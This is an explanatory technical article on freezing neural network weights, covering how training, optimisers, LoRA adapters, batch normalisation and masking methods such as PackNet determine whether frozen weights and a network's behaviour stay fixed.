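# Freezing Neural Network Weights: What It Stops Training from Changing and What It Does Not

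## How training changes weights, and what "unchanged" can mean

Freezing means excluding some of a neural network's weights from training while the others continue to change. A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in these tables, and they determine what the network computes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them.

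Developers freeze weights to save computation, to keep a model's existing skills, and to protect safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, while the model learns something new. How well this works depends on what is supposed to stay the same. Even in a network with only two weights, a frozen weight can keep its exact value while the behaviour that depended on it reverses.

### One training step

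Training repeats a short cycle many times over. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used training library, walks through it in a few lines of code. In the forward pass, the network computes a prediction from some input. A loss function turns the gap between that prediction and the desired answer into a single number, the loss. The backward pass, or backpropagation, then works out for each weight how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the weight's gradient. Finally the optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The simplest rule is gradient descent:

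w ← w − η·g

Here g is the weight's gradient and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. A positive gradient means that raising the weight would raise the loss, so the rule lowers the weight. Common optimisers such as AdamW add terms, some of which can change a weight even when its gradient is zero. Fine-tuning runs the same cycle on an already trained model, usually with a narrower set of data.

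The network f(x) = w2·w1·x has one weight in each of two layers. With input x = 1 and weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5, it outputs 1. If the target is 3, the loss ½(f − 3)² is 2, and its derivative with respect to the output is f − 3 = −2. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry this derivative back through the layers. The weight w2 multiplies its input, w1·x = 2, so its gradient is −2 · 2 = −4. To reach w1, the derivative passes through w2, which multiplies it by 0.5. Multiplying by the input x = 1 then gives w1 a gradient of −1.

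Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight slightly would reduce the loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w1 to 2.1 and w2 to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.89.

If w1 is frozen, the same step changes only w2, and the output rises to 1.8. Each further step removes 40% of the remaining error, until w2 settles at 1.5 and the output reaches the target of 3, with w1 unchanged. The network can also learn a target of −3. The first step takes w2 from 0.5 to −0.3, which reverses the sign of the output, and w2 ends up at −1.5.

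| Situation | w1 | w2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both trainable, target 3, after one step | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| w1 frozen, target 3, after one step | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| w1 frozen, target 3, end of training | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| w1 frozen, target −3, end of training | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| w2 frozen, target 3, end of training | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

Freezing w1 would have kept the output from changing only if w1 were 0, because the output is then 0 whatever the value of w2. What the trainable weights can learn therefore depends on what the frozen ones compute. Theorists have proved results of this kind for much larger networks.

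### Gradients pass back through frozen weights

In the table's last row, w2 is frozen and only w1 changes. The gradient of w1 is still −1, because the error signal still travels back through w2, which multiplies it by 0.5. Freezing a weight removes the need to calculate its own gradient, but the weight is still used to calculate the gradients for earlier layers.

In large networks, how much computation freezing saves depends on which gradients training still needs. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications for an N × N weight matrix W. The forward pass computes y = Wx, where x is the layer's input. The backward pass computes the gradient for x, which the earlier layers need, and the gradient for W. Each of these three products takes N² multiplications. Freezing W skips only the gradient for W, so about two-thirds of the work remains.

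On a phone, multiplying by the frozen weights can take up an even larger share of the computation. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a trainer that saves memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. Where it recomputes them, it multiplies by the same frozen matrix three times in one training step. They also emulated the phone's arithmetic with the model Qwen3.5-4B and found that rounding the frozen weights to 8 bits clearly raised the error in the trainable weights' gradients, while rounding them to 4 bits ruined those gradients.

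One could try to save more by also blocking the backward flow through frozen weights. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 335-million-parameter language model. Each machine trained a quarter of every feed-forward block, the part of a layer that holds most of its weights, and froze the other three quarters. Training worked as long as the frozen quarters passed gradients back. When only the trainable quarter did, the gradients exploded partway through training. When one frozen quarter, chosen at random on each step, also passed gradients back, the model was still worse, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 17.38 instead of 16.44.

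The exception is a run of frozen layers at the input end of the network. No trainable weights come before them, so they don't have to pass gradients back, and the backward pass can stop at the first trainable layer. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that with the first k of L layers frozen, the backward pass takes 2(L − k) elementary steps instead of 2L. With 20 of 24 layers frozen, that is 8 steps instead of 48. *DINO-MX* (2025), a framework for training image models, freezes the first few layers by default, on the grounds that early layers capture general features that transfer well to new tasks.

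### Adapters

Developers can also freeze every original weight and add new ones. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced a weight matrix W by

W' = W + BA

where W stays frozen and training changes only B and A. These two matrices are thin. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. In GPT-3, d can be 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million weights, while an adapter with r = 4 holds about 98,000. B starts out as all zeros, so BA is zero too and training begins from exactly the original model. In practice a constant factor usually scales BA.

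The equivalent in the two-weight network is to freeze both w1 and w2 and add to w1 a trainable number c that starts at zero. The output for x = 1 is then 0.5·(2 + c). Training raises c to 4 and the output from 1 to 3, while w1 stays at 2 and w2 stays at 0.5.

When training ends, a developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it. Merging computes W + BA once and stores the result in place of W, so the model runs as fast as it did without the adapter. The stored matrix then differs from W, even though W was frozen during training. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W (up to rounding error).

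Frozen weights may also differ from the original weights before training starts. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) rounded a model's weights to 4 bits each, froze the rounded copy and passed gradients through it to 16-bit adapters. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, and they found no loss in performance compared with 16-bit fine-tuning. This result seems to conflict with the ruined 4-bit gradients on the phone. However, the two teams used different 4-bit formats, and Zheng and colleagues traced their 8-bit errors to recurrent layers, where an error in a weight carries over from each word to all later ones. The models that Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned have no recurrent layers.

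### What developers want from freezing

The most reliable benefit of freezing weights is that it saves computation and memory. An optimiser such as Adam stores extra numbers for every weight it trains, but none for frozen weights. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut memory use during training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and raised training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens (word fragments) per second on each processor.

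Networks trained on new material often lose abilities they had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1.3-billion-parameter models a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts and then tested them on a separate set of questions. After full fine-tuning, the score on those questions fell by 89%. With LoRA it fell by 71%, even though LoRA freezes every original weight, so freezing those weights was clearly not enough to keep the old answers. With their own method, the score fell by only 11%. That method gives the model a large table of memory slots and, on each step, trains only a few hundred slots that the current material uses unusually heavily. The memory model started from a higher score than the others, so the percentages aren't perfectly comparable.

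*NeST* (2026) notes that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safety training even when the new data are harmless. Some researchers have therefore looked for the weights that safety depends on and protected them. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes one method that freezes a group of middle layers and trains the rest. Researchers at NC State found that freezing safety-critical neurons preserved a model's safety characteristics during fine-tuning, and *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of safety within 1% after 1,000 training iterations. But in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), freezing such neurons mostly failed to prevent fine-tuning from weakening safety. The suggested reason is that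 fine-tuning may create new routes around the frozen neurons, much as w2 compensates for a frozen w1.

### Four claims about a frozen weight

Some of this disagreement is easier to follow once the claims are apart. Someone who describes a weight as unchanged could mean any of these:

- The stored number is the same after one training step.
- The stored number is the same after the whole training run.
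- The network behaves the same.
- Nobody can change the number.

A weight can stay unchanged on one training step and change on the next. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the memory method on a small language model with three memory tables of 16,384 rows each. On every step, a mask lets at most 512 rows per table change, or about 1.38 million trainable numbers in total, and the rest are "frozen for that step". Because the selected rows differ from batch to batch, as many as 44 million numbers may change over the whole run.

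Filippova and colleagues give a case with a longer interval. In their main experiments, 32 processors each held a full copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and froze part of that copy for 100 steps at a time. The processors then averaged their changes and wrote the result into every copy, including the parts that a given processor had frozen. The frozen weights on one processor would therefore have appeared fixed over 99 steps, even though the averaging later changed them.

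A model's behaviour can change even when its original weights stay the same throughout training. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned their model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on medical exam questions using plain LoRA, which kept all of its roughly 494 million original weights frozen. Its accuracy on the exam rose from 34.4% to 39.0%, but its perplexity on ordinary text got 17% worse and its accuracy on general trivia fell from 25.6% to 19.3%. Full fine-tuning lowered trivia accuracy further, to 16.3%, so LoRA did reduce the forgetting. This is one small model and one subject, but a single case is enough to show that such changes are possible.

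Weights can also change without changing a network's output. If the two-weight network goes from w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.5 to w1 = 4 and w2 = 0.25, both weights are different but the output is the same for every input. Comparing two weight files number by number therefore shows whether the weights are identical, but if they differ, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the behaviour changed.

A frozen layer keeps computing the same function, so the same input always produces the same output. With w1 frozen, the intermediate value w1·x stays at 2 for x = 1, because nothing trainable comes before it. With w2 frozen, w2 still halves its input, but training can change that input. The final output is safe from training only if no trainable weight can affect it.

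Ordinary freezing does not stop people from changing a weight's value. In PyTorch, a developer freezes a weight by setting its `requires_grad` flag to `False` in the training script. Anyone else who has the weights can set the flag to `True` in their own script or overwrite the number directly. Preventing that would take other measures, such as controlling access to the file or the hardware. Even those measures would protect only the number, not the network's output. If a manufacturer etched w1 = 2 permanently into a chip, anyone who could still set w2 could make the network output 3 or −3.

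## How freezing is done, and why a frozen weight may still move

An optimiser can change a weight only if the developer has included that weight among those it updates and the update is nonzero. Common ways of freezing a weight try to prevent one of these conditions. Some only set the gradient to zero, which doesn't guarantee a zero update with most optimisers in use.

### The flag and the optimiser in PyTorch

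PyTorch stores weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as one layer's weight matrix. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes how each tensor's `requires_grad` flag affects training. During the forward pass, PyTorch records an operation for later differentiation only if at least one of its inputs needs a gradient. During the backward pass, it stores a gradient in a weight tensor's `.grad` field only if the tensor's flag is `True`. If a developer freezes a weight tensor before training by setting its flag to `False`, its `.grad` field stays `None`, Python's marker for an absent value.

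PyTorch's `requires_grad` flag applies to a whole tensor, so it can't freeze only some of the tensor's weights. In *Freezing part of the Layer Weights*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, one user tried to freeze the first 100 rows of a matrix with `decoder.linear.weight[:100].require_grad = False`. The line ran without an error but froze nothing. The expression `weight[:100]` creates a temporary tensor, and the misspelt `require_grad` only adds an unused attribute to that tensor before Python discards it. With the correct spelling, PyTorch would have raised an error.

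The optimiser checks only whether `.grad` holds something and ignores the flag. In another forum thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, the user ptrblck showed this with a single weight and the Adam optimiser. An ordinary step took the weight from −0.8696 to −1.8696. Then ptrblck set the flag to `False` and wrote a gradient of 1,000 into `.grad` by hand, and Adam moved the frozen weight to −2.6148. On the next step the gradient was exactly zero, but Adam still moved the weight, to −3.1908. The weight stayed still only once `.grad` was `None`.

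Few people write gradients by hand, but a leftover gradient has the same effect. One can remain if a developer sets the flag between a backward pass and the optimiser's step. Routine clearing of old gradients can also leave one. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, clearing now replaces gradients with `None` by default, which makes the optimiser skip the weight, but a developer can choose to fill them with zeros instead, and the optimiser then takes its step. Zeros were the default before version 2.0, so older training scripts may still depend on them.

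The safest choice, as the people in ptrblck's thread agreed, is to leave frozen weights out of the optimiser. The developer gives it only the tensors whose flag is `True`. Leaving a weight out freezes it even if its flag is still `True`, but the backward pass then computes and stores an unused gradient for it. The optimiser clears old gradients only for the weights it holds, so the unused ones accumulate from step to step. They can't move the frozen weights. But if the developer limits the total size of all gradients in the model, a common precaution, the accumulated gradients make the trainable weights take smaller and smaller steps.

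PyTorch still passes gradients back through frozen weights, so setting `requires_grad=False` on later layers does not keep earlier ones from training. A user in *How do I freeze the weights of a model and still compute* worried that it would.

### Cutting or erasing the gradient

Developers can also cut the gradient at a chosen point inside the computation. PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) lists `detach`, which returns a tensor with the same values but without the record that leads back to the weights. The equivalent in JAX, a numerical library from Google, is `stop_gradient`. In JAX's example, applying `stop_gradient` to x changes the derivative of x² at x = 3 from 6 to 0 but leaves the value of x² at 9.

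The position of the cut determines which weights it freezes. In the two-weight network f(x) = w2·w1·x, a cut around w2 freezes w2 and leaves the gradient of w1 at −1. A cut around the product w1·x freezes w1 and would also freeze any layers before it. In PyTorch, a weight behind such a cut has no gradient, so the optimiser skips it. JAX returns a gradient of zero, which the optimiser processes like any other.

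To freeze individual entries of a tensor, developers often set their gradients to zero after the backward pass, for example with `param.grad[:, 1:10, :, :] = 0`. This saves no computation. It also doesn't affect the gradients of earlier layers, because PyTorch has already computed them by then. One user in *Freezing part of the Layer Weights* had worried that a zero in the middle of the chain rule would wipe them out.

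Another user in that thread argued that zeroing a weight's gradient is mathematically the same as freezing the weight. This is true for plain gradient descent, since w − η·0 = w. Zeroing the gradient also worked for the person who asked the question, even though their optimiser used momentum, because the weights were already zero and their gradients were zero from the first step, so no momentum had built up. With nonzero weights and a different optimiser, the same line of code can fail to freeze the weights.

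### Splitting the weights in JAX

In JAX, a network is usually a function that takes its weights as an argument, and the developer chooses which arguments to differentiate with respect to. *Training a subset of parameters*, a tutorial for the JAX library Haiku, uses this choice to freeze a layer. It splits the weights into a trainable and a non-trainable group and passes them to the loss function as separate arguments. The loss function merges the groups to compute a prediction, but the training step computes gradients and applies updates only for the trainable group, so the frozen weights stay the same.

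The tutorial demonstrates this on a three-layer network trained to recognise the numbers 0 to 9, with the middle layer frozen at its random starting values. Before training, the network answered 3 for nine of the ten numbers. After 10,000 steps it got all ten right, and the middle layer still had its starting values.

Optax, a library of optimisers for JAX, offers another way to freeze weights. After applying momentum and weight decay, Optax adds a final update to each weight. Its function `set_to_zero` can replace that update with zero, which, according to Optax, leaves the weight unchanged. The *Transfer learning* guide for Flax, another JAX library, recommends using different optimisers for different weights in most situations, and frozen weights can go to `set_to_zero`. The order matters because weight decay still changes the weight if a developer zeroes the gradient first and then passes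 it through AdamW.

Optax's `masked` function is also easy to mistake for a way to freeze weights. It applies an optimiser to the selected weights only, and Optax describes the other updates as "passed through". The raw gradient therefore becomes the update, as matthias-wright learned in *Freezing a subset of the parameters using Flax and optax.masked* after asking what had gone wrong. Optax adds updates to the weights and relies on the optimiser to supply the learning rate and the minus sign, so a supposedly frozen weight moves by the full gradient in the direction that raises the loss. In the two-weight network, w1 has a gradient of −1 and would fall from 2 to 1, whereas an ordinary training step would have raised it to 2.1.

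| Method | Computes the frozen weight's own gradient? | Can the optimiser still move the weight? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `requires_grad=False` before training | No | No, as long as `.grad` stays `None` |
| Leaving the weight out of the optimiser | Yes, unless the flag is also off | No |
| `detach` in PyTorch, from the first step | No | No, as long as `.grad` stays `None` |
| `stop_gradient` in JAX | No, returns zero | Yes, through weight decay |
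| Zeroing the gradient after the backward pass | Yes | Yes, through weight decay or momentum |
| Splitting the weights in JAX | No | No |
| Zeroing the final update in Optax | Yes, unless the compiler removes the unused work | No |

### Why a zero gradient can still move a weight

Weight decay pulls every weight a little towards zero on each step, which keeps weights from growing large. In PyTorch's *AdamW*, this happens before the optimiser uses the gradient:

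w ← w − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. The gradient doesn't appear in the formula. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9999. After 10,000 steps, the weight is down to about 37% of its original value (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37), so a w1 of 2 would be about 0.74. With PyTorch's default λ of 0.01, about 90% would remain.

Most developers lower the learning rate over the run, which also weakens the decay. The total shrinkage depends on the sum of the learning rates at every step. If η fell linearly from 0.001 to zero over the 10,000 steps, with λ at 0.1, the weight would keep about 61% of its value.

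Momentum has a different effect. It makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. In its basic form, PyTorch's *SGD* (stochastic gradient descent) keeps a running total b for every weight:

b ← μ·b + g

w ← w − η·b

Once the gradient g is zero, the momentum buffer b is multiplied by μ on every step. With μ = 0.9, the weight moves by 0.9 times its last step before the freeze, then 0.81 times, then 0.729 times, and so on. These moves add up to μ/(1 − μ) = 9 times the length of that last step.

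In the two-weight network, the first step raises w1 from 2 to 2.1. If the developer zeroes w1's gradient after that, w1 still moves to 2.19, then 2.271, and so on towards 3, covering 99% of that distance in 44 steps. Adam also keeps an average of past gradients, which is why ptrblck's weight moved by 0.576 even though its gradient was zero.

PyTorch's SGD has a weight decay option too. The optimiser adds λ·w to the gradient after the developer has zeroed it, so zeroing the gradient doesn't prevent this decay either. A training script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, multiplies the updates of frozen weights by zero, which removes the weight decay, according to a comment in the code.

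### Optimisers that treat a tensor as a whole

The optimisers SGD and AdamW update each weight separately. LARS and LAMB also rescale the step for a whole tensor, using the ratio of the size of its weights to that of the proposed change. In *How can i freeze weights in element-wise*, a forum user named Thomas points out that, with LARS or LAMB, fixing some entries of a tensor is therefore not equivalent to removing them from the tensor.

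Suppose a tensor contains a frozen weight of 3 and a trainable weight of 4. Its size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is 5. Without the frozen weight, it would be 4. If the optimizer scales each step in proportion to this size, the trainable weight takes a step 25% larger than it would if the developer stored the frozen weight in a separate tensor, even if the frozen weight never moves.

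With Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, a frozen weight can still move. Muon replaces the matrix of running totals with (approximately) the nearest orthogonal matrix, which mixes the entries. For example, suppose the running totals form a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the last entry is zero because the developer has zeroed that weight's gradient on every step. The nearest orthogonal matrix has rows (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45). Its last entry is −0.45, so Muon changes the frozen weight.

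Thomas's solution avoids both this problem and weight decay. The developer keeps the fixed values in a separate tensor that isn't passed to the optimiser. In the forward pass, a mask selects each entry from either that tensor or the trainable one. The optimiser may still change the trainable tensor's entries at the fixed positions, but the network never uses them.

### Numbers that change outside the optimiser

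Some models contain numbers that training changes without using gradients. The usual example is in batch normalisation layers, which are common in image models and rescale their inputs using the inputs' mean and variance. In training mode, a batch normalisation layer calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of examples. It also updates running averages of both, which it uses later when the model makes predictions.

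In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, a batch-norm layer updates its running averages of the mean and variance during the forward pass whenever it is in training mode. By default, each batch moves them a tenth of the way towards its own values. If the stored mean is 0 and the new data have a mean of 5, the stored mean reaches about 3.3 after ten batches. Neither `requires_grad=False` nor a filtered optimiser prevents this, because the averages aren't trainable weights.

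Switching the layer to evaluation mode with `eval()` fixes this. It doesn't freeze the layer's trainable scale and offset, as a reply in *Train BatchNorm2D with Training and Evaluation Modes* points out, so the developer has to freeze those separately. PyTorch recommends calling `model.train()` when training a model, but that call puts every layer back into training mode, so the developer has to call `eval()` on the frozen layers again afterwards.

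The user who started that thread had instead frozen the scale and offset and set the update rate of the running averages to zero, but left the layer in training mode. All the stored numbers stayed the same, yet the layer didn't seem frozen, because in training mode it still normalised each input with the mean and variance of the current batch. Its output for one image therefore depended on which other images were in the batch.

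Keras, another popular library, combines these settings. According to Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, setting `trainable = False` on such a layer stops updates to its averages and makes it normalise with the stored ones. If the model is already compiled, the change takes effect only after another call to `compile()`. Datumbox's *The Batch Normalization layer of Keras is broken* reports that frozen layers kept updating their averages until version 2.1.3, and still normalised with the current batch after that. Most language models use other kinds of normalisation, without running averages, so they don't have this problem.

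Tied weights, which two layers share, can keep training after a developer tries to freeze one of the layers. Many language models use one matrix both to turn tokens into lists of numbers at the input and to score possible next tokens at the output. If a developer leaves the input layer out of the optimiser but includes the output layer, the shared matrix still trains. Cutting the gradient at the input isn't enough either, since the matrix still gets a gradient from the output. Setting `requires_grad=False` on the shared tensor freezes both layers. To freeze only one, the developer first has to give each layer its own copy.

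Merging a LoRA adapter also changes the base weights, for example with the `merge_lora` function in *LoRA Fine-Tuning*, NVIDIA's guide to its own tools. Subtracting the adapter again leaves a rounding error, which can be noticeable in 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, a common one, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding an adapter's contribution of 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.9961. Keeping a copy of the original file is safer than subtracting the adapter.

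### Freezing exactly, and checking it

In PyTorch, the following steps hold whole tensors exactly still:

1. Look for tied weights, and separate them if only one use should stay fixed.
2. Set `requires_grad` to `False` on every tensor to be frozen, and set its `.grad` to `None`.
3. Only then create the optimiser, from the tensors whose flag is still `True`.
4. Copy all the model's tensors, including running averages.
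5. During training, switch frozen batch-normalisation layers back to evaluation mode after every call to `model.train()`.
6. Compare the model with the copy after the first few steps and again at the end, before merging any adapter.

The copy and the comparison take a few lines:

```python
before = {k: v.clone() for k, v in model.state_dict().items()}

# training happens here

changed = [k for k, v in model.state_dict().items()
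           if not torch.equal(v, before[k])]
```

The list `changed` should contain no frozen tensors and normally all the trainable ones. An empty list usually means that the developer forgot `.clone()`, so `before` points to the live tensors and the code compares the model with itself.

`torch.equal` requires exact equality, whereas `torch.allclose` by default accepts differences of up to about one part in 100,000. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and PyTorch's default weight decay, AdamW shrinks a weight by one part in a million per step, so a check with `allclose` after the first few steps would miss the change. Even `torch.equal` treats 0 and −0 as equal, although their bits differ. For a bit-for-bit comparison, one can reinterpret both tensors as integers with `view` and compare those.

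Many training setups keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimiser and a rounded 16-bit copy for the forward pass. Any check that frozen weights have stayed fixed should use the 32-bit copy, because rounding can hide small changes in the 16-bit copy. For example, if AdamW shrinks a weight of 2 by 0.01% per step, the 32-bit value changes immediately, but the bfloat16 value stays at 2 for about 20 steps.

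To freeze single entries within a tensor, the developer can use Thomas's method or write the saved values back after every step. In PyTorch, a function registered with the optimiser's `register_step_post_hook` runs after each step and can restore the frozen entries before the next forward pass. This gives the right values even with Muon. In JAX, the developer can freeze whole tensors by splitting the weights, and can compare the frozen group before and after training to check that it has not changed.

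Keeping chosen weights fixed is a solved engineering task for a developer who controls the training run. The known ways a frozen weight can still change all have short fixes, and an exact comparison of the weights before and after training would expose any that the developer had missed. Once other people have the file, a checksum can show whether its contents have changed.

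## Masks that protect single weights or whole subnetworks

To freeze a scattered selection of weights, developers use a mask, an array with a 1 for each trainable weight and a 0 for each frozen one. The safest place for the mask is at the very end of the training step:

w ← w − η·(m ⊙ u)

Here u is the optimiser's full update, including momentum and weight decay, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Where m is 0, the weight keeps its value. Masking the gradient instead would still let momentum and weight decay change the weight, because the optimiser applies both afterwards.

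When u is masked, the optimiser still accumulates gradients for the frozen weight. If m later switches from 0 to 1, the weight's first step includes momentum built up while it was frozen. Resetting the optimiser's running totals for that weight avoids this.

### When freezing preserves behaviour exactly

A mask can freeze any set of weights, but with most sets the network's behaviour can still change. Freezing preserves an output exactly if every weight on every path from the input to that output is frozen and no trainable unit feeds into those paths. A unit, or neuron, computes one of the numbers in a layer's output. The frozen weights must include offsets and any stored normalisation values.

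Units in the first protected layer receive only the network's input, through frozen weights, so the same input gives the same values as before training. Units in the next protected layer receive only those values, again through frozen weights, so their values can't change either. The same is true of each later protected layer, up to the output. A self-contained subnetwork is a part of a network whose units receive only the network's input or each other's values, always through frozen weights.

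Suppose the two-weight network is the old part, with a unit a = 2x and an output of 0.5·a. A developer adds a new unit b = v·x + r·a and a second output p·a + q·b. Whatever values training gives v, r, p and q, the old output for x = 1 will still be 1, because none of these weights is on the path from x through a to the old output.

Now suppose b also feeds into the old output through a weight s, so that the old output becomes 0.5·a + s·b. Even with s frozen at 0.1, the old output rises from 1 to 2 if training raises b from 0 to 10. The new unit can therefore take input from the old one, but it can't feed into the old output without risk of changing it unless s is frozen at exactly 0.

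This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because changes in trainable weights can cancel out, as when w1 doubles and w2 halves. Ordinary training does nothing to make them cancel, though. "Exactly" here means apart from rounding, since a larger network may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model rarely meets the condition. Language models are usually transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a shared list of numbers that all later layers take as input. A trainable unit in any layer can therefore affect the output, and masks that freeze safety neurons leave many units trainable.

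### A new column for every task

The most direct way to meet the condition is to build a new network for each task and let it read from the old ones. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained one network, or column, on a video game and froze it. They then placed a second column with random starting weights beside it and trained that on another game. In its basic form, layer i of column k computes

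h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k)·h_(i−1)^(k) + Σ_(j<k) U_i^(k:j)·h_(i−1)^(j) )

where h is a layer's output, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the connections from older columns, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The sum covers only columns with j < k, so an old column never reads from a newer one. Its outputs stay the same however the new column trains.

Because the old columns are frozen, training the new one cannot make them forget what they learned. Rusu and colleagues tested whether the new column benefits from the old ones by comparing average scores during training with those of a fresh network on the same game. On altered versions of Pong, two-column networks averaged 209% of the fresh network's score, compared with 181% for fine-tuning a whole pretrained network and 35% for training only its output layer. Some of the gain probably came from the larger network, since a new column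 beside a frozen column of random weights still reached 134%. On other Atari games, two columns did about as well as full fine-tuning (132% against 133%), but kept the old skill intact.

The method needs a whole new column for each task, although Rusu and colleagues found that the networks used only a fraction of the added capacity. Choosing the right column also requires knowing which task is being run.

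### PackNet

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, avoided most of this growth by reusing weights that the first task could do without. They started from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and repeated a cycle of pruning, freezing and retraining:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights to zero, ignoring their signs.
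3. Retrain the remaining weights on the same task to recover most of the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, with a new output layer. The forward pass also uses the frozen weights.
5. Prune only the weights that the new task has just trained, retrain the survivors and freeze them.
6. Go back to step 4 for each further task, as long as free weights remain.

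After the first round, they also froze the offsets and, in networks with batch normalisation, the scales and running averages. The table gives the share of images that each approach misclassified after the network had learned three more tasks. The percentages in the headings are the share of weights pruned after ImageNet. The share was 75% for each later task.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, 50% | PackNet, 75% | Separate networks |
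| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 29.33% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 25.72% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 18.08% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 10.09% | 9.75% | 8.65% |

PackNet performed within a few percentage points of separate networks, using a 595 MB file instead of 2,173 MB. Its small drop in accuracy on ImageNet comes entirely from the pruning in steps 2 and 3. PackNet preserves the pruned network exactly, so its ImageNet error stayed constant as it learned the other tasks. The comparison method, Learning without Forgetting, freezes nothing and trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier responses. Its ImageNet error rose to 39.23%.

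PackNet's new weights can feed into old units, which would normally break the condition for exact preservation. To prevent this when classifying an ImageNet picture, the network applies a stored mask that sets all weights trained for later tasks to zero, just as s had to be zero in the two-unit network. The user therefore has to know which task a picture belongs to, and the network can't perform all its tasks in a single pass. The masks take little space. Once a task has trained a weight, every later task also uses it, so it's enough to store the number of the task that first trained each weight, which takes two bits per weight for four tasks.

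Mallya and Lazebnik also tried a version that needs no mask at run time. They pruned whole filters (the units of an image network) and set to zero every weight leading from a pruned filter to a surviving one. New filters could then take input from old ones without sending output to them, so the network could run all tasks at once. But they could prune only about 30% of the filters without a substantial loss on ImageNet, and most of those were in the last few layers. The error on birds was 35.73%, hardly better than the error from training only a new output layer.

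Even ordinary PackNet eventually runs out of free weights. The first pruning freed 67 million of VGG-16's roughly 134 million weights. The next task kept about 17 million of these and the one after that about 13 million, which left 37 million free. The error on cars rose from 16.00% when cars were the first added task to 18.34% when they were the second and 19.91% when they were the third.

### Learned masks over units

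A developer using PackNet has to decide in advance how much each task may keep. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training decide, with masks over units instead of single weights. For each task, every unit has a learned number a between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. A steep function pushes most of these numbers close to 0 or 1, and a penalty in the loss discourages a task from using more free units than it needs. For a weight that leads from unit j to unit i, the gradient becomes

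g' = [1 − min(a_i, a_j)]·g

where a_i and a_j are the largest values that any earlier task gave the two units. The weight is fully frozen only if earlier tasks used both units. This is enough. If an old task used i but not j, its mask silences j, so nothing passes through the weight. If it used j but not i, its mask silences i.

If the masks were exactly 0 or 1, every old task would keep a self-contained subnetwork. In practice they are only nearly binary, so protected weights can drift slightly. Serrà and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, where multiplying a gradient by 0.01 makes the step a hundred times smaller. With Adam, a constant factor would almost cancel out, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. A weight meant to be 99% frozen could then move at nearly full speed. Applying the factor to the update u instead of the gradient would avoid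 this.

They tested the method on eight image collections in random order and scored it by a "forgetting ratio", where 0 matches the accuracy of a network trained on all tasks together and −1 matches random guessing. After the eighth task, hard attention scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, freezing everything except the last layer −0.44, and ordinary training −0.66. Progressive networks forget nothing, so their −0.11 must reflect worse learning, which the ratio also measures. All methods had the same total number of weights, and a progressive network has to divide them among the tasks in advance.

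Hard attention also runs out of capacity over a long series of tasks, and *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that performance then drops drastically. Its proposed remedy allows small, controlled changes to protected weights. This gave better results on long series, but the weights are no longer preserved exactly.

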